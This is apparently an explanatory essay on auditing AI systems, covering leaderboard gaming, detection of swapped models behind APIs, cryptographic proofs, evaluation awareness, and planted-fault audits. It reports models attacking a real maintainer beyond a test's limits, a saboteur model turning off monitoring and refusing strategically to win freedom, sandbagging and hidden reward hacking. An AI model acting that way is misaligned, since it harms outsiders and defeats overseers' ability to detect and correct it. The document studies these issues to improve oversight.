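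Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko about auditing around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". An engineer can point out which few documents matter, explain an odd result, or mention a test that nobody wrote up. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because without one it cannot audit that role's work.

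This criticism applies more to reviews based on documents than to the arrangement Anthropic has since adopted. According to Sizov, the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But encouraging staff to share information is weaker than requiring them to answer, and six people cannot match every role at a leading developer. Working closely with staff may also make it harder for evaluators to stay independent.

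Chiodo objects to the redactions too, arguing that a company that reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because publishing some security details could help attackers. But Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, told Krywko that redaction would be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one. The November redactions show why the motive is hard to judge, since withholding information that could speed up other developers might serve safety but would also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

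Auditors also need a criterion to judge against, which access alone cannot provide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute about the risk of losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. Evaluators working inside a company therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards from such judgements if outsiders never see the evidence behind them.

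## Is the system that was tested the system in use?

In 2015, it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The test results were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars polluted in normal driving. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) that a company could build the same deception into a machine-learning system.

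A correct result can also mislead when nobody intended to cheat. Suppose an auditor finds that a screening tool misjudges 4.8% of applications. The vendor may be supplying employers with a cheaper version than the one the auditor tested. The vendor's engineers may have adjusted the tool until it did well on tests they knew. Or the auditor's data may not resemble the applications employers receive. If the tool misjudges 4% of typed applications and 20% of scanned ones, and 5% of the auditor's sample was scanned, the error rate is 4.8%. For an employer who receives 40% of applications as scans, it would be 10.4%.

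### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

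Meta had labelled the leaderboard version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The technology news site The Decoder reported that the unoptimised version did significantly worse on the leaderboard.

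*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard using records of about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one the company offered to the public.

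LMArena disputes the charge of favouritism. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also argues that score differences between identical submissions are only noise. In its example, the scores were 1069 and 1054, with overlapping confidence intervals.

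But noise is enough to make selective publication worthwhile. The interval for the higher score was plus or minus 27 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 14. If a company submitted ten identical models and published only the highest score, that score would be about 21 points too high on average. With 27 models, it would be about 28 points too high. The gain can be larger when the versions differ. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten added about 100 points.

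Companies whose models appear more often on the leaderboard also collect more of its questions and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of this data and tested them on a benchmark of similar questions. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the benchmark resembles the leaderboard, this result doesn't show whether the model became more useful in general or only better at leaderboard questions.

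Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their main recommendations are reasonable. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Testing many versions is a normal part of development, so an auditor has no reason to forbid it. Instead, the auditor should lock in the version before the official test and make the company disclose its earlier attempts. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid. Those conditions should include the exact version and settings.

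### Fresh questions and unannounced samples

An auditor who suspects that a company has tuned a model to a public test can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose the model gets 92% on 500 public questions and 81% on 500 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 11 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder, which the auditor can check by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before either was published. If the older model does equally well on both, the suspicion of tuning is much stronger.

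If the model runs on the company's servers, every private test question passes through the company's logs, so the auditor should treat a question as known to the company once it has been used. Replacing the questions makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's. Running an earlier model on the new questions makes the comparison easier, if the auditor still has access to one.

Even a secret test is no use if the company gives the auditor a different system from the one it sells. To check this, the auditor can buy access as an ordinary customer and run the same test without notice. If the system screens job applications, an employer could agree to mix test applications with real ones. The test requests should arrive at random times over days or weeks, because a provider may switch to another model when its usual one is busy. If 5% of requests go to another model, 100 randomly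 timed requests have a 99.4% chance of reaching it at least once.

The questions also need to resemble real use. Outside monitors often check these services with multiple-choice or short-answer questions and set the model to always output its most likely next token. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that users often want long answers and let the model choose at random among likely tokens. A service can therefore pass the monitors' test and still give users worse answers.

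### Recognising a model by its answers

A sample that reaches the wrong model is useful only if the auditor can tell that it came from a different model. This is difficult when a service returns only text. The provider may have replaced the model with a cheaper one or *quantised* it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing power.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to identify themselves usually gave only their family name and developer. Direct questions about their size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model's writing style. These did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantised version, although similar classifiers in earlier work had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

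Gao and colleagues compare a service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. In their basic set-up, the auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source. The auditor then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, answers from different sources should match as closely as answers from the same source.

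Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. The difference score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, which is 6. The auditor then shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" among the answers many times and recalculates the score each time, to see whether chance could produce a 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a score that high, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

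This test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised models and models with hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where software can send requests to a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. Each audit cost less than $1.

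A difference does not prove fraud, because a provider might have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the settings. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. The tests used *fingerprinting*, which sends a set of chosen questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised.

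Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on six endpoints whose true models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. For the test by Gao and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was 4.67% and the miss rate was 18.67%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error is unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. But six endpoints are a small basis for these rates. Even if the rates are right, a single flag can be wrong. If one service in ten used a substitute, about 22% of the services that fingerprinting flagged would be honest.

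A matching fingerprint does not show that a service works properly. Three resellers offered a model they called Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fingerprinting confirmed the name in each case. Yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 83.8% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

Benchmark scores alone do not reliably identify a model. A model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but differ on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%). Auditors therefore need to check both a model's identity and its performance.

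### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Honest providers also differ from one another, because each decides how random the answers are, whether to discourage repetition and which standing instructions to add. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas partial substitution makes a few answers stand out. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this difference.

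The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service, then uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely it would have been to write each reply. The *surprisal* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have a high surprisal. The auditor scores each reply as follows:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the expected total is 30, the standard deviation is 5 and the actual total is 48, then z is 3.6. The auditor adjusts the randomness setting of the local copy until the 200 scores balance around zero, which removes much of the effect of a provider's honest choices. The service fails if the number of replies with z above 3 exceeds a threshold. Mei and colleagues set this threshold beforehand, at between 5 and 8, by simulating 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

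Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected no substitutions when they were calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation.

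The test was worst at detecting the substitute most like the advertised model, its own previous release. When the developer's platform served that release with long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release handled a quarter of 400 requests. The test also usually flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every request, so a flag is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation before reaching a verdict. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test on closed models.

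### Proving a score without revealing the model

Statistical checks always leave some doubt about which model answered. Cryptography can remove much of that doubt while letting the company keep the model secret.

The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a random number. No one can learn anything about the weights from the code, and the company cannot feasibly find a second model that fits the same code. If the company later swaps the model, it can no longer produce valid proofs for that commitment.

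A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. Under the screening formula from earlier, an applicant with four years' experience, a relevant degree and no career break scores 70. The company can prove that it knows a formula that fits the commitment and gives this applicant 70, without disclosing the numbers in the formula. To prove an accuracy score, it does the same for every application in the test set and proves that its count of correct decisions is right.

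Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, with lookup tables for other operations. The company encodes its record of all the steps as a polynomial and commits to it. A polynomial is an expression such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5, though this one has perhaps a million terms. The auditor checks the polynomial at a few random points.

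This works because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. One common system has about 10^76 points to choose from. In a simplified version of the check, a false record would therefore have less than a 1 in 10^70 chance of passing at a single random point.

The same commitment can link the audited model to the one customers use. When a customer sends a request, the company returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Without this proof, the company could keep proving facts about the audited model while running another one for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the *deployment integrity gap*, and their system does not close it.

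### Costs and secure hardware

Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long proofs take on a desktop workstation. A model with 110 parameters normally takes about 5 millionths of a second to produce an answer, while proving one answer took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. A proof took about 0.7 seconds for a small neural network with 7,800 parameters and about 8 seconds for the largest model they tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. Proving 10,000 test answers one at a time would take about two hours for the small network and nearly 22 hours for the image classifier.

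These figures don't show how computing time grows for larger models. An image classifier with only 415,000 parameters also took about 8 seconds, because the software padded both calculations to the same size. A model with 70 billion parameters is 20,000 times as large as the biggest one in these tests, though researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs for language models too.

*Secure hardware* is much cheaper. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. When it loads a program and a model, the chip calculates a code that identifies them and signs it with a key that the auditor can verify. The auditor runs the test inside this environment and records the code. Customers can later check that the service they use has a signature for the same code.

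The table shows the main options, with figures that Scaramuzza and colleagues measured or collected from other studies.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | Models in these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | The cryptography | About 80,000 to 130,000 times ordinary use | 110 and 7,800 parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of 1 answer in 1,000 | The cryptography and the random sampling | About 300 times ordinary use, on average | 110 parameters |
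| Secure hardware | The chip's design and its maker | 1.05 to 2.13 times ordinary use | Two older image classifiers |
| Calculation split among several parties, with hidden test inputs | That the parties do not collude | 22 seconds per token | A language model with 7 billion parameters |

Secure hardware looks like the only practical choice in the table for a large model that serves many users. Cai and colleagues also see it as a way to prove a model's identity, though this depends on providers adopting it. But a flaw in the chip can expose the model or let someone fake the result. Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on the chip, and an auditor can check them months later, so they suit occasional audits of small models such as credit scorers.

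Proving a random sample of answers is a useful compromise. If a provider sends 10% of its requests to a substitute and the auditor demands proofs for 100 answers chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains no substituted answer is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The provider must not be able to predict which answers the auditor will choose, and it must record every answer in a tamper-evident log before the auditor chooses.

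### When a valid certificate misleads

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a certificate can be mathematically valid and still provide almost no information about how a model treats its users. The proof shows only that a committed model obtained a certain score on a particular dataset. People who rely on the certificate also assume that the model would do about as well on similar data, which is safe to assume only if the company committed to the model before it knew the test data.

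Luck and colleagues built models that exploited knowledge of the audit data. One was more than 99% accurate on that data but less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. In fairness tests on three datasets, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was close to zero on the audit data and close to 100 percentage points on other data. Standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data did not reliably detect the manipulation.

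Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data has little effect on a model. A certificate for it failed because the guarantee assumes that each person's record appears only once in the training data, and the proof does not verify this.

The main experiments used decision trees, which can easily memorise individual cases, and Luck and colleagues describe their evidence on neural networks as preliminary. Customers would probably notice a model that was wrong 70% of the time. A more realistic threat is a company that would gain from particular errors. In the paper's example, an insurer passes an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly denies many claims, and no single customer can see the pattern.

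Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as described, and the other three are vulnerable if auditors use public test data, as the schemes' designers suggest they could.

The repair for accuracy and fairness is to change the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test data and sends it to the company.
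3. The company proves the committed model's score on that sample.

The company can no longer fit the model to the test, so ordinary statistics apply. Let *t* be the highest error rate the criterion allows, *n* the sample size and δ a margin for chance. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + δ. The probability that a model that meets the criterion fails is then at most 2*e*^(−2*n*δ²), as is the probability that a model with a true error rate above *t* + 2δ passes.

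Suppose the criterion allows 5% errors, and the auditor uses 10,000 samples and a margin of 2 percentage points. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is 7% or less. A pass supports the claim that the true rate is at most 9%. The chance of passing a model whose true rate is above 9%, or of failing one whose true rate is 5% or less, is at most about 0.07%. Halving the margin to 1 point requires 40,000 samples. The formula behind these numbers is cautious because it works for any error rate. For rates near 5%, an exact calculation would allow a margin of less than 1 point with the original 10,000 samples.

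The repair requires a new sample for each audit, because the company sees the data during the test. Cryptographic methods could keep the data hidden even then, or an auditor could check the model continuously on users' data, but Luck and colleagues leave comparing these options to later work. The new order also doesn't fix the privacy certificate, which concerns training data that the company chooses itself. They suggest that each person could sign their own record so that a company couldn't count it twice, but they haven't worked out an efficient and secure way to do this.

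### What a proof leaves open

Even the repaired procedure certifies only the model and the population the auditor sampled. It doesn't cover the rest of the system, such as the employer's pass mark, unless the proved calculation includes it.

Zero-knowledge software converts a model's weights to whole numbers, and the rounding can shift the model's outputs by up to 0.1%, according to Scaramuzza and colleagues. That is harmless for most applicants, but it could change the decision for someone very close to the pass mark. The auditor should check how many cases are that close before accepting a proof about the converted model.

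Even if a proof shows that the deployed model has the same weights as the tested one, the model could still behave differently when it detects a test. Any update to the weights also requires a new commitment and a new proof.

The most serious gap is the choice of metric and data. Suppose the vendor proves how often its screening tool agrees with experienced recruiters. If those recruiters tended to reject people with career breaks, even a perfect proof would certify only how closely the tool copies them. To find that fault, the auditor would have to question the recruiters' decisions, which the proof assumes are correct.

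## Can an audit find what a model does not show under test?

A model may behave differently for customers than it did under test, even if an auditor confirms that they receive exactly the same model. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a capable language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often contain invented companies and implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change the model's behaviour.

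Auditors also miss faults that nobody thought to measure. If an audit has no criterion for dependence, a chatbot could pass every test for bias, privacy and dangerous advice while steering lonely users into depending on it.

### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real work, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a violation rate of 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. If the audit tolerates a rate of up to 3%, the model passes even though it breaks the rule in real use.

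An audit also yields less evidence when the model recognises some of the tests. After 100 runs without a violation, an auditor can normally say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3%. If the model recognised the test in 80 of those runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. From those 20, the auditor can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 14%.

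To make this correction, the auditor has to know which runs the model recognised as tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the auditor can search this *chain of thought* for remarks about tests. The auditor can also ask the model afterwards what it thought the task was for. With white-box access, the auditor can use a probe, a simple classifier, to check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that this internal signal follows a regular mathematical relationship with model size. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

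### Changing only the user

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce on a related ability, which they call user awareness. They gave models the same tasks and changed only who appeared to be asking.

Zhong and colleagues assembled 280 identities in four groups of 70. The first group was well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The second was made-up people with the same employers. The third was celebrities from outside AI, and the fourth was invented members of the US public. The main experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which shows the model the user's email address. They also put the user's name and job in a memory file.

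The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude chose what to do in ethical dilemmas and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded answers out of 10, and responded to requests on the border of what it should refuse. Every identity received the same items, about 100 per task.

Compared with ordinary users, famous people in AI lowered Claude's confidence in its own conduct by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades by 0.11 points out of 10. Unknown people with the same employers caused smaller shifts in the same direction, so the model was responding partly to the employer and partly to the person.

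Average effects this small would seldom change an audit's verdict, but the effects were much larger for a few individuals. Confidence fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, which is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts. Claude refused famous AI people outright about as often as anyone else, although it responded with more suspicion to some of them and less to others.

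Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and significantly in 16 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Older models often mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, yet their behaviour still shifted. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models the recognition is "no longer visible", though Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of cases.

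These results probably overstate how common the effect is. Zhong and colleagues chose the tasks and the main Claude models because they had shown an effect in a pilot. Tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed cheating, had shown none. Most of the measurements cover a model's self-reports or grading, and few cover its behavior in consequential work. For Claude Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out some mentions of the user.

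An auditor's name and email address could help a model recognise both who is using it and that it is being tested. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they would miss behaviour that appears only with real names. An auditor can easily check whether a model's behaviour depends on the user by running the same items from several accounts, including those of ordinary customers, and comparing the results.

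### The July incident in the UK

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

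Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the attack would look more like a factual mistake than a willingness to harm people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

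After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model what it would do therefore tells auditors little about what it does in the middle of a long task.

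The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task, but they don't have the information about training needed to confirm it.

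They also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was more general. In each, a model had to solve a security challenge and could attack someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
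| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. Its score is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if the attack were easy.

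Another reason the low rates for the newer Claude models are hard to interpret is that these models may just be better than Mythos 5 at noticing when someone is checking. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it respects its limits) in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

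A test can understate a problem if the model thinks it is being examined and behaves better than usual. The test can also overstate the problem, because a model that thinks the whole environment is fake may do things it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result might overestimate what it would do on the real internet.

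Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 used that justification when acting against real people, and some models have said they were in a simulation during ordinary use. A violation under test is therefore still mostly reliable evidence, but a clean result is much less reliable if the model recognised the test, and the auditor may not be able to tell whether it did.

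The investigation covers only security challenges and depends heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. It does not estimate how often the models would attack outsiders in other kinds of work.

### Searching for a fault nobody has defined

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set out to measure hacking skill in July, but it discovered the attacks when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. Its researchers wrote a measure of attacks on outsiders only afterwards, and that measure detected the behaviour in most of Mythos 5's runs.

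Searching for a known kind of fault is comparatively simple, even at a large scale. Anthropic had found four incidents in which a configuration error let its models reach the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

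Before anyone knows what to look for, auditors have to explore. They hold long and varied conversations with the model, search its training data, and examine its internal activity for anything odd. The statistical guarantees that Zhou and colleagues developed for adaptive searches don't cover this exploration, because they apply only when auditors have defined failure in advance.

If such a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may be poor. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Researchers can test a search method by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. This is the same idea as slipping wrongly scored applications into a recruiter's work.

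### What planted faults show about auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

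More trials with people are hard to arrange because a team that knows the answer cannot take part again. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with auditing agents, which are language models with investigative tools. An agent working alone on Marks and colleagues' model found the objective 13% of the time, often because it stuck to an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another level of the program combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

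Repetition alone would not be enough. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone still has to pick out the right answer from about nine wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were essential to success.

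Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This helps once someone has identified the behaviour. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Its output was a large number of suspicious transcripts, which people then had to read.

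Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 practice models to find out which tools help auditors most. They chose 14 faults, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in four models. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the fault, through example conversations or documents describing it, with two kinds of training to deny it. An auditing agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about its fault.

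With an ordinary chat window, the agent found the fault in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse, although one of them helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. On the models trained more strongly to deny their faults, the internal-activity tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

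An auditor may therefore have access to a model's weights but be unable to use them well, which qualifies the case for white-box access. The agent often failed to use helpful tools or followed false leads. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models then reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might use the same tools better.

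None of these rates measures how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and a run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. False alarms matter a lot when serious faults are rare. If 5 models in 100 had a serious fault, an auditor who caught all five and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag about 15 models, and only a third of those would be faulty.

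*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind trial at Anthropic with five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two with no such training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally works on the company's audits had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the other two.

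The trial shows that the method can work, but five models are far too few to show how reliably. At 95% confidence, finding three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and with only two sound models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had flagged the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but its summaries and average scores obscured them. For example, if five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02. The researcher caught these models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. For rare and serious misconduct, an auditor should look at the worst cases before the average.

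These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. One was asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour, and it stopped the crash by turning off the monitoring. Concealment can make detection much harder. In December 2025, UK AISI announced a game that tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on an ability test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

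### From planted faults to natural ones

Suppose auditors find seven of ten planted faults and 14 natural ones, which nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 14 are about 70% of the natural faults, so there are about 20 in all and six remain. But if natural faults are only half as easy to find, the 14 are about 35% of them, so there are about 40 in all and 26 remain. Auditors can't tell from the trial which estimate is right.

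AuditBench used the same 14 faults throughout, but the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers planted the faults and trained the model to deny them. A detection rate therefore depends on both the auditor and how the faults were planted, and nobody knows which way of planting them is closest to how faults arise in ordinary training.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Researchers can also plant only faults they have thought of, and auditors from the same field are likely to think of similar ones. In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find. A developer's model has not usually been trained to deny its faults, and some natural faults show up in any ordinary conversation.

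Automated agents have also found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its exploring agent found several behaviours of Claude 4 that the company then described in its published documentation, including a tendency for conversations to drift towards "spiritual bliss". Because these behaviours were not planted, there is no list of what the agent missed.

Planted faults are still useful for comparing methods and rejecting weak ones. If a method misses a model trained to sabotage tasks openly, its failure to find faults in another model shouldn't reassure anyone. Finding every planted fault is a necessary test, but an auditor can't assume that a method that passes will find natural faults at the same rate.

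Evaluation awareness widens the gap between how a model behaves under test and how it behaves elsewhere. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models received an improper order to release another model. In its reasoning, it considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing would make it look trustworthy and might win it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. The auditor could tell that the refusal was strategic because the model had written down its motive. If newer models write down less of what they recognise about tests, as Transluce found they do with users, an auditor could count the same refusal in the model's favour.

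### Watching the model in real use

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that tests "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors also need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that anyone is watching. Steinhardt is not convinced by having people evaluate random samples of real interactions, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Chiodo's proposal addresses evaluation awareness. An auditor who reads a random sample of real work sees what users receive, however the model behaves in tests. Comparing the sample with test results can also show whether the tests were misleading. If a model breaks a rule in none of 3,000 test tasks but in 12 of 3,000 similar real ones, something about the tests is making it behave better, even if its reasoning never mentions the tests.

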